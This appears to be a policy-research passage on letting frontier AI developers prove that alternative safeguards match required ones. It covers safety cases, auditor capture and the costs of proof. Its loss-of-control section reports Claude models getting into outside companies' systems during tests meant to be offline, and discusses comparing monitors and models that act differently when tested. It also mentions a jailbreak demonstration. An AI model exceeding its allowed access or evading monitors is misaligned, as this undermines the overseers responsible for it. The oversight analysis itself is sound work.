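Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as having four parts: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The reader is supposed to assume the system is unsafe unless the case shows otherwise. An ordinary safety case argues that a system is safe enough, but a developer could use the same structure to argue that an alternative is as safe as what a rule requires.

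Suppose a rule required human experts to do the six weeks of testing from the earlier SB 53 example, and a developer wanted to use its two-week automated method instead. A safety case for the switch might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | The automated method finds at least as many serious weaknesses in the model's biology safeguards as the human experts do, with a margin of two percentage points |
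| Scope | One version of one model, which people use by typing. The case lapses if the developer changes the safeguards or gives the model new tools |
| Argument | Both methods search copies of the model in which other engineers have planted weaknesses. The planted weaknesses resemble those that outsiders found in earlier models after release. The method that finds more of them will therefore find more real ones |
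| Evidence | The automated method finds 372 of 400 planted weaknesses (93%), and the experts find 360 (90%). The interval for the difference runs from 0.9 points worse to 6.9 points better |

The numbers are invented, but a developer could run this experiment. The evidence meets the margin, so the weakest step is the claim that planted weaknesses resemble real ones. An automated method might be excellent at finding the types of weakness that engineers think to plant but useless at finding new types. A reviewer could approve the two-week method on condition that a few experts keep looking for new types. A reviewer who received only test scores might not have noticed this limitation.

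The best argument for safety cases, which Buhl and colleagues also make, is that writing out each step helps other people find the faulty one. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Critics say safety cases create false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Defenders can point out that practitioners mostly consider them effective, but practitioners would rarely see a catastrophe that proved them wrong.

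### Expert estimates

Where nobody can test a step in the argument, the developer has to ask experts how likely it is to hold. Before the biology trial, Hong and colleagues collected forecasts from subject experts and people with strong forecasting records. On average, the forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. These forecasts were about twice the actual rate for the internet group and five times the actual rate for the AI group.

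Those forecasters overestimated the danger, but experts who work for an applicant may be more likely to underestimate it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a May review, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

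The AI Futures Project proposes averaging risk estimates from several outside assessors. Averaging cancels the errors of individual experts but not the errors they share, and people who read the same papers and lack the same data share many. An equivalence test has an advantage because experts may be better at judging which of two safeguards is stronger than at quantifying the strength of either, much as banks were better at ranking borrowers than at measuring their risk.

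### What assessors could conclude in 2026

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's safety cases in 2026 and repeatedly found the conclusions more convincing than the arguments for them. In March, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of causing a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions, though it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It was also more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

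In its May review, METR agreed that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate for this conclusion and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. METR relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

A reviewer deciding on an equivalence exemption would have had to reject both arguments as Anthropic first presented them, even though METR agreed with both conclusions. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR appears only after release, when an exemption from a pre-release safeguard would already have taken effect. A regulator could deal with this by granting exemptions in stages, starting with a small group of users.

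Even with more access, assessors could reach only broad conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the central estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Two careful groups could easily disagree about whether a company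 had crossed a threshold within that range.

Other reviews were narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report, for which many companies have begun sharing internal information, contains no numerical estimates of risk. A regulator could not use such a report to apply a numerical margin, even if its judgments were sound.

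Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide audits into four levels of assurance and judge that the top two, which rely least on trusting the company, are not yet feasible. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

### Passing the test without meeting the goal

Volkswagen's cheating software produced strong but misleading evidence that its diesel cars complied with emissions limits. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit on nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, from a different maker, mostly stayed within it.

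More laboratory testing would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The cars could have passed a non-inferiority trial with thousands of laboratory runs, because repeating a test reduces the influence of luck but doesn't correct for differences between the test and ordinary use. AI models may also behave differently when people test them, so an evaluator needs some evidence from ordinary use.

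A safeguard can also pass its tests and fail in practice without anyone cheating. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so the company's reviewers could not see what they were missing.

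Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had published its February risk report while the gap was open, without considering those platforms as a source of risk. In August it raised its estimate of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said that similar unknown problems now seemed more likely.

A developer that applied for an exemption using these filters could have proved, by attacking them directly, that they worked as well as the required ones, and still have been wrong about its program as a whole. The tests would have measured *f* where the filters ran, but the filters blocked nothing on the contractor platforms. An application should therefore include evidence of coverage, such as an independent count of all the routes to the model and the share of traffic on which the safeguard operates. This evidence is much easier to collect than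 evidence about weapons, and in this case it would have been more useful.

### Misuse, theft and loss of control

Equivalence is easiest to prove for misuse, provided the developer is replacing one safeguard with a similar one. Testers can attack two filters thousands of times, and because both filters face the same attackers, nobody has to estimate how many terrorists there are. The evidence depends on the quality of the attacks, so testing should include attacks that skilled people devise for each filter and should continue after release. Proving that a model needs no safeguard is much harder. For the strongest models, the developer would have to rely on evaluations that are now too easy for those models or on trials far larger than the one Hong and colleagues ran.

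The number of known thefts of model weights is a poor guide to how secure they are, because successful thieves try not to leave traces. The AI Futures Project judges that US companies' security is far from able to withstand a hostile state, so matching the industry's usual practice would not show much. But engineers can sometimes prove that two security measures are equivalent without observing any thefts. If a rule limited the data leaving the computers that hold a model to one gigabyte a day, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about five and a half years. A developer using different equipment could show by measurement that the equipment enforces the same limit.

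That proof covers only one route, and a thief might instead bribe an employee, carry out a disk or find a connection that nobody had listed. Comparing two whole security programs means asking expert attackers to try to break into both, and a failed attempt shows only that those attackers did not succeed with the time and budget they had. It is therefore reasonable to use an equivalence clause to replace individual security measures, but not the entire program.

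Loss of control is the hardest case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes a claim-by-claim argument about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend. It claims that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade a model's behavior without anyone knowing. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how the company trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic describes what they show in terms ranging from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely". Together they justify a stronger conclusion only if they would not all miss the same problem.

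Another claim is that if such misalignment existed, catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose "very unlikely" misalignment has a probability between 1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely" mitigation has a probability between 50% and 75%. The chance of unmitigated harm is then between 0.25% and 2.5%. An alternative program could double the risk and still fit the same description, so a reviewer could not judge equivalence from these words.

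A developer could still compare two systems for monitoring its models by planting records of known kinds of misbehavior among ordinary ones and counting how many each system found, as with the planted weaknesses. Real incidents are too few for this purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models got into outside companies' systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had left out. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search with only a 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four one time in sixteen.

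Planted records can show that a new monitor is as good as the required one at catching misbehavior people already know how to recognize, but not that it is as good at catching the kinds nobody has thought of, which are central to the fear of losing control of AI. For this risk, a regulator could have the developer run both monitors for a trial period, then compare what each catches before letting the developer switch off the required one.

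## Who should check the proof, and can the checker be captured?

Any checker can be captured, meaning it comes to serve the firms it oversees. The best evidence supports an arrangement in which the developer neither chooses nor pays the checker, and someone else repeats part of the checker's work. No U.S. frontier AI law requires this yet.

### Four routes to capture

Money is the most familiar route to capture. A checker that wants a firm's business next year has a reason to be lenient this year, even if nobody offers a bribe. Staff who used to work for a firm, or hope to, may see its problems the way the firm does. A checker may also depend on the firm for information and learn only what the firm chose to measure and disclose. Political pressure comes instead from the officials who control a checker's budget and career.

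Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds several of these routes to capture in a proposal for federal legislation that OpenAI published in June. OpenAI wants a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate the most capable models. Khan argues that CAISI could hardly avoid hiring people from the companies it evaluates, because the expertise barely exists anywhere else. CAISI would also work with developers to decide how to measure AI's ability to improve itself, and would use figures they supply. Khan points out that whoever defines that benchmark also decides what counts as dangerous.

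An exemption is more exposed to capture than a uniform rule. US agencies usually publish a draft of a binding rule, take comments and explain the result, and Khan credits this openness with preventing capture when rules are revised. An exemption concerns one firm, and much of the evidence is confidential. The applicant gets the whole saving and will spend heavily to win it, while the added risk falls on a public that may not know about the application. Bias is also hard to recognize in a single decision. Economists found it in German banks' risk models by pooling results from 45 banks, and there are far fewer frontier developers. But a captured uniform rule does more damage because it is weak for every firm.

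Even mild bias weakens the case for an exemption over a fixed rule. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 applications are sound, suppose capture raises the share of weak programs that the reviewer approves from 20% to 40%, or from 8 programs to 16. The exemption then beats the fixed rule only if a wrong approval does less than about 3.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, compared with 6.75 times without capture.

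Four kinds of checker could judge a developer's proof.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays it | Where it is most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own staff | Government | Government, sometimes through fees on developers | Political pressure and reliance on the developer's information |
| IVO that the developer hires | Developer | Developer | Fear of losing the client |
| IVO that the government assigns | Government | Developer, through a common fund | Reliance on the developer's information |
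| Developer's staff acting for the regulator | Developer, under the regulator's authority | Developer | The employer's deadlines and control over careers |

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay a checker comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit from a firm they hire and pay. Auditors visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water. As formal safeguards, the state recertified audit teams every two years, let a firm audit the same plant for at most three years running, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

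Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. By random draw, 240 plants stayed in the old system and 233 entered a new one with four changes:

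- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

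Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system cut false passes by 80%, to about 6%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations.

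In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully about the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed, though they have weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They warn that the results may not apply to other industries. AI differs in an important way. A second engineer can remeasure sulfur dioxide and get a comparable number, and an AI regulator could similarly repeat an attack on a filter, but not a judgment that a model is unlikely to escape human control.

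The old system also matters for AI policy. It already licensed auditors, rotated them and could take away their licenses, but these safeguards did little while the plant chose and paid the auditor and nobody repeated the measurements.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA lets employees of some aircraft manufacturers approve parts of a design on its behalf, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. These employees know the product far better than an outsider would, but they work for the manufacturer.

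Boeing had such employees when the FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The airplane's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS took its data from one of two sensors that measure the airplane's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018 a faulty reading set it off more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in similar circumstances the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

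The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blames Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy. It also blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributes to regulatory capture. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, the report found that Boeing employees performed FAA duties under a structure that created conflicts of interest, and that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

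The investigators found that Boeing employees with delegated authority knew a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, but did not report this to the FAA. The certification guidance assumed a response time of about four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with delegated authority, 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" in their work.

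In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators had concluded more narrowly that delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays closely involved. In this case, the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports on another review, which found the process effective. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, said the review dispelled the idea that the United States must completely rebuild its certification system. Peter DeFazio, the Democratic chairman, replied that 346 people had died "because the system failed". Boeing and the FAA suggested that the airplane's certification had complied with the regulations, and the committee took this as evidence that the regulations themselves were flawed.

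This case shows how a regulator can keep its formal authority but lose the knowledge it needs to use it. It cannot show how often delegation fails, because it involves one airplane and has no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. Airliners also became much safer during decades in which the FAA delegated work. Frontier AI regulators start with less knowledge than the FAA had. Under the EU's "similarly safe or safer" test, the developer's staff make the comparison without even a formal duty to act for the regulator.

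### Licensed verifiers or government examiners

An IVO hired under the FRONTIER Act could see the developer's unredacted records at any time, which would make it less dependent on what the developer chose to show. It would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the head of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on the IVO market, the IVOs' independence from the AI industry, and ways to preserve that independence.

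A yearly report could expose capture, but it would not remove the cause, because the developer would still choose the IVO. Illinois's audit law also lets developers choose their auditors, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, predicts a "race to the bottom" there as auditors compete to cause their customers the least trouble. Bullock thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest and licensing could prevent this, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary write rules for IVOs.

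Supporters of IVOs answer that the threat of losing a license would keep the verifiers strict. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the IVO model and takes no corporate donations, wants competing verifiers that can improve their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law.

The threat of losing its license only weakly deters an IVO from leniency if the government waits for failures to appear. Suppose an IVO has approved five programs that are worse than they look, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a visible failure. The IVO has about a 5% chance per year of losing its license because of a failure, but it could lose a client immediately by writing a strict report. Competition then rewards leniency unless officials actively look for bad approvals.

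Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes compliance (whether a developer follows its published safety framework) from adequacy (whether that framework meets the federal minimum). Private bodies might eventually check compliance, but only the government would ever judge adequacy.

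The change would come in three phases, separately for each type of risk:

| Phase | Who examines compliance |
|---|---|
| One | Government examiners only |
| Two | Government examiners, plus an IVO that the developer selects |
| Three | One IVO that the developer selects and one that the government assigns |

A risk area would move to the next phase only after the regulator certified that enough qualified IVOs existed. Government examiners would permanently keep doing some of the work in every area so that they could reproduce an IVO's findings. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. ARI would also cap the share of an IVO's revenue from any one developer, rotate examiners, restrict moves between examiners and developers, and review any large difference between two examiners' findings.

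ARI's distinction between adequacy and compliance fits an equivalence exemption well, though ARI does not propose one. The government would decide whether an alternative is as good as the rule (adequacy), and an IVO could check whether the developer carries out the approved program (compliance).

The main objection to having the government check the proof is that it may not be able to. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. ARI itself doubts that the government could keep up with continuous examinations as developers, models and risks multiply. Khan replies that private assessors are useful when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier labs. Government assessors might also be quicker to set up and more independent.

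Having only a few labs to check does not guarantee a manageable workload. The NRC expected only 49 reactors to switch fire programs and still badly underestimated the work. But a shortage of experts would also affect private checkers, which have to recruit from the same few people. Bullock argues that this kind of capacity takes far longer than a few months to build, which is a reason to start before an emergency.

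Government examiners could also be captured. An earlier bill by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors might give CAISI about $100 million a year, but Khan notes that faster hiring procedures would not close the pay gap with industry. Examiners who can double their salaries by moving to a developer have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Officials who punish or favor a firm

Officials who can grant exemptions can also deny them to critics or rush them through for allies. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration showed how hard it can be for outsiders to tell punishment from precaution.

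When Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, the Defense Department responded by labeling the company a "supply chain risk", which barred contractors from using its products on government projects. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that this was unlawful retaliation. *Judge* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the finding that officials acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'". They had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

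EFF, a civil-liberties group that filed briefs in the case, explains in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that the court left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. A developer that publicly criticizes the government therefore has clearer protection than one that quietly refuses a request.

The order that restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model came from a different department, Commerce, and is harder to judge. On June 12 the department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the department's letter gave no specific details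 of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 Anthropic announced the end of the restrictions on both models.

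Combs (2026) raised the obvious suspicion in the title *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* The earlier retaliation and the lack of written reasons support it. However, officials had a plausible worry, since Mythos-class models are unusually good at hacking. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Judge Lin's ruling concerned the Pentagon's label and did not settle the motive for the June order. Bullock takes no position on whether the order was wise, but criticizes the government for improvising it under laws not designed for AI and without due process for the company.

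An exemption would give officials similar leverage over a developer, because they could threaten to withdraw it. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to assign research teams to the government's priorities. These may be good safety measures, but Anthropic agreed to them while negotiating over models it could not sell and preparing to go public.

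Both federal legislative proposals limit emergency powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order to suspend a model would need a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would expire after 90 days. A provisional order would last 45 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

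An equivalence clause would need similar limits on ordinary decisions, including published criteria and written reasons. It should also let someone challenge an approval. If only the applicant can appeal, officials can be sued for refusing a sound program but not for approving a weak one, so the process favors approval. Workers can challenge OSHA variances, but a frontier model puts the general public at risk, so a legislature would have to name an office to act for the public.

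### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Repeating the checker's measurements has the strongest support, but a regulator could not simply copy Gujarat's 20% recheck rate. An audit team there could take on 15 plants a year. If a fifth of plants got a second visit, a team that falsified every report had a 96% chance of at least one of its plants being revisited. At the same rate, an IVO that falsified every report for two frontier developers would have only a 36% chance of being rechecked. Because there are so few developers, the regulator can and should repeat the decisive tests in every application.

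The experiment also supports having someone other than the developer choose and pay the checker. Duflo and colleagues reason that repeat measurements give checkers weak incentives if a reputation for leniency still wins them customers. That criticism applies to ARI's plan, because its fund would handle the payments but the developer would still select one of the two IVOs in phase three. Assigning both would be closer to the system that worked in the experiment.

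The 737 MAX reviews support keeping enough experts inside the regulator to understand the applicant's system. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a single failure. But the FAA had never heard of one test result, and a second measurement could not have made up for that. A developer applying for an exemption should therefore have to disclose unfavorable tests as well as the ones it relies on, and face penalties for leaving any out.

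Courts can expose political misuse, but slowly. Judge Lin's final ruling came about six months after the dispute began. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that the department still considered the label in force, and a separate case over a second legal basis for it was pending in Washington. A developer could release several models in that time. If officials gave written reasons with each decision, a court or a rival with a similar application could see sooner whether they had applied the same test to everyone.

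Revenue caps and cooling-off periods for staff are sensible and cheap, but neither the Gujarat experiment nor the 737 MAX reviews tested them. Rotation did not prevent false reporting in Gujarat, where 29% of auditors' readings were false passes even though auditors already had to change clients every three years.

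## Does the exemption favour the largest developers?

Proving equivalence costs large and small developers roughly the same, but an exemption often saves more for developers with bigger budgets. Exemptions therefore tend to favour the largest companies, and this effect was substantial in banking. However, if complying with a rule costs every developer the same amount, an exemption may be worth most to a newcomer.

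### The break-even budget

Suppose an application costs $20 million, including tests and outside checkers, and an approved alternative saves the developer 2% of its yearly compute budget. Applying pays for itself within a year if that budget exceeds $1 billion ($20 million ÷ 0.02).

| Yearly compute budget | Saving | Net result in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $4 million | −$16 million |
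| $1 billion | $20 million | 0 |
| $10 billion | $200 million | +$180 million |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | +$980 million |

The budget in the bottom row is about the size of OpenAI's. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, so Anthropic would recover the cost of an application in about ten days.

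The French developer Mistral is much closer to the point where applying would pay for itself. It borrowed $830 million in March to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to Laurent's *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA* (2026). If that were a year's compute budget, a 2% saving would fall $3.4 million short of the cost of applying. Mistral has since raised another €3 billion, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d'euros pour étendre sa « couche d'IA souveraine »* (2026), and the saving may now exceed that cost.

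The answer also depends on which part of the budget the exemption affects. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. An exemption that saved 2% of the cost of those runs would have been worth $10 million, so even OpenAI would have lost money by applying. The break-even budget halves if the exemption lasts two years instead of one, and doubles if the application has a 50% chance of refusal.

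### What happened to small banks

Banks that wanted to replace fixed risk weights with their own models faced a similar calculation. They had to pay for years of data collection and for specialist staff before they could hold less capital against safe loans.

The CMA's *Barriers to entry and expansion* (2015), a working paper from the UK's competition authority, gives the example of a £100 mortgage on a house worth roughly £125 to £143. A bank using the fixed weights needed about £2.80 of capital, while one using its own model needed about £1. For a £100 mortgage of less than half the house's value, the bank regulator's figures imply £2.80 with the fixed weights and 26 pence with a bank's own model. Metro Bank (2016), a small lender, complained that its large rivals could hold as little as a tenth of the capital for the same loans, which was accurate for the safest mortgages.

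Principality, a Welsh building society, began developing its models in 2006, applied for approval in July 2012 and received it in August 2013. The regulator's review took 13 months, but preparing the evidence took six years, so a faster review would not have helped much.

An optional alternative to a fixed rule can hurt small firms that keep following the rule, at least in the theoretical model of banking in Hakenes and Schnabel's *Bank Size and Risk-Taking under Basel II* (2006). One large bank competes with many small local banks for deposits, and only the large bank can afford the fixed cost of a new method for calculating capital requirements. Its safe loans then need less capital, so it can offer depositors more. The small banks lose customers or have to match the offer, and with less profit to protect they make riskier loans. Total risk in the banking system can rise even if the large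 bank measures its own risks perfectly. The harm arises because only some banks can afford the new method, and small banks can gain if every bank uses it and adopting it is cheap.

British mortgage data fit part of this theory. *Specialisation in mortgage risk under Basel II* (Benetton, Eckley and colleagues, 2017) covers about 7 million mortgages from 2005 to 2015. Of the 93 lenders, 19 used internal models, including the six largest. Before 2008 every mortgage had the same risk weight. Afterwards the lenders with models had their biggest advantage on mortgages that were small relative to the value of the house.

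The researchers compared interest rates before and after the change, between lenders with and without models, and between safer and riskier mortgages. The third comparison removes effects of the 2008 financial crisis that were the same for both kinds of mortgage. Compared with other lenders, those with models cut their rates on safer mortgages, relative to riskier ones, by an extra 0.31 percentage points and increased the share of safer mortgages in their lending by an extra 11 percentage points. The riskier mortgages became concentrated in smaller lenders, which probably had weaker risk management. Benetton and colleagues point out that this could make small lenders more likely to fail and large ones less likely, so the effect on the stability of the whole system is unclear.

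In *Leverage Regulation and Market Structure*, Benetton (2018) estimated the effect on competition. He used detailed data on more than a million mortgages from 2015 and 2016 to model how borrowers choose lenders and how lenders set rates, then simulated a market in which every lender calculated risk weights in the same way. Market concentration was 20–30% lower in the simulation.

### Europe's data-protection law

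The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows that a uniform rule can also favor large firms. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018 and recorded which outside companies supplied their advertising, hosting and other services. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They tended to keep the biggest ones, notably Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

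Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3% higher. Regulators issued few fines in 2018, so some websites may have stopped worrying about them. Use of such suppliers had also been growing for years, which makes it hard to say how much of the rebound would have happened anyway.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have kept the large suppliers because those suppliers had better products or complied better with the law. An official finding of equivalence could similarly attract customers who want a supplier that regulators have already examined, and this would be worth more to the developer than the compute saved by the exemption.

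The direct costs of the GDPR were smaller than the market effects might suggest. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones and estimated that the law raised the cost of data by 22% but total production costs by only 0.1–0.6%. In a presentation, Jiménez Hernández cited industry surveys in which large organizations spent more than 40 times as much on compliance as small and medium-sized ones. Compliance was therefore far from a purely fixed cost, but it may still have taken a larger share of small firms' budgets, since a large company can easily be hundreds of times the size of a small one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that the total cost was modest but fell on small firms.

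### When the exemption helps a newcomer

Frontier rules apply mainly to a handful of large companies, and start-ups below the threshold don't need an exemption. But revenue varies widely even among the leading developers. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* notes that in late 2025 every dedicated model developer except OpenAI and Anthropic had yearly revenue below $1 billion.

The better argument for the exemption is that a rigid rule may hurt a newcomer more. Suppose a rule requires a testing protocol that costs every developer $60 million a year. A newcomer with a compute budget of $500 million has an equally safe method that costs $10 million. Under the rigid rule, the newcomer spends the equivalent of 12% of that budget on the protocol. With an exemption, it saves $50 million a year, or $30 million in the first year after paying $20 million for the application. A rival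 that spends $50 billion would save the same $50 million, which is 0.1% of its spending.

The break-even budget of $1 billion applies only when the saving is proportional to the developer's size, as it is for a rule that takes up a share of every training run but not for one that requires a fixed set of tests. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a 2026 theoretical paper, finds that an overly strict rule can force the provider of a general-purpose model out of the market. A newcomer with little money would probably leave first.

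A newcomer still needs $20 million before it can save anything, and investors may not lend it the money for an application that officials could refuse.

### Developers that release their weights

Some developers, including Mistral, let anyone download their models' weights. These developers are often smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic, and equivalence is harder for them to demonstrate. Users can run a downloaded model on their own computers, so its developer cannot check who they are, filter their requests or withdraw the model. If a rule requires such controls, an alternative would have to work inside the model itself. For example, the developer might leave dangerous biology out of the training data.

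Testers could not compare a filter on a hosted model with protections built into a downloadable one by counting successful attacks. Each attacker has to get past the filter separately, but one person who retrains a downloaded model to remove its protections can give the altered copy to everyone. Testers would need to estimate how much time and money it takes to remove the protections the first time, and regulators could not recall the weights if the estimate was wrong.

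A developer could argue instead that its model adds little danger because more capable ones are already available. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. But closed models have safeguards, so their availability does not show that the same abilities are safe without safeguards. An equivalence clause should define its goal by the result, such as how much help a malicious user can get, so that it does not automatically exclude open release. Some developers would still fail that test, but this would reflect a real difference in risk, not only in budgets.

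### Making proof cheaper

The most direct remedy is to let other developers reuse a successful proof, as oil and gas companies could reuse the EPA's methane analysis. If a later developer could adopt an approved AI safeguard for $2 million by showing that it met the same conditions, the break-even budget would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. The developer would still have to test the safeguard on its own model, because a filter that works on one model may fail on another.

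Copying weakens the incentive to apply first, because each developer may wait for a rival to spend the $20 million. A regulator could accept joint applications or make later adopters repay part of the cost. If five developers split the cost, each pays $4 million and the break-even budget is $200 million. But a joint application can still be poor, as the diving contractors' incomplete application to OSHA shows. Sharing a safeguard also adds risk, because an attacker who finds a flaw in it can use that flaw against all five developers.

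Publishing equivalence decisions conflicts with protecting trade secrets and security. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their transparency reports to protect both, as well as "risk-prevention mechanisms", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. If equivalence decisions had the same exception, a developer could redact the mechanisms that others need to copy.

A regulator could publish the test and keep the method secret. Rivals would learn what the applicant had to show, how large the margin was, how many attacks the testers ran and what conditions the regulator imposed, but not how the filter works or which attacks nearly got through. This would save them the cost of designing a test, though they would still have to invent a safeguard, and it would help attackers much less than the full file would. Even a general description of a security measure could help a thief, so for these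 measures the regulator could show the file to other covered developers under a duty of confidentiality. That would be practical with so few companies, but because they would be the applicant's closest competitors, it would protect security better than it would protect trade secrets.

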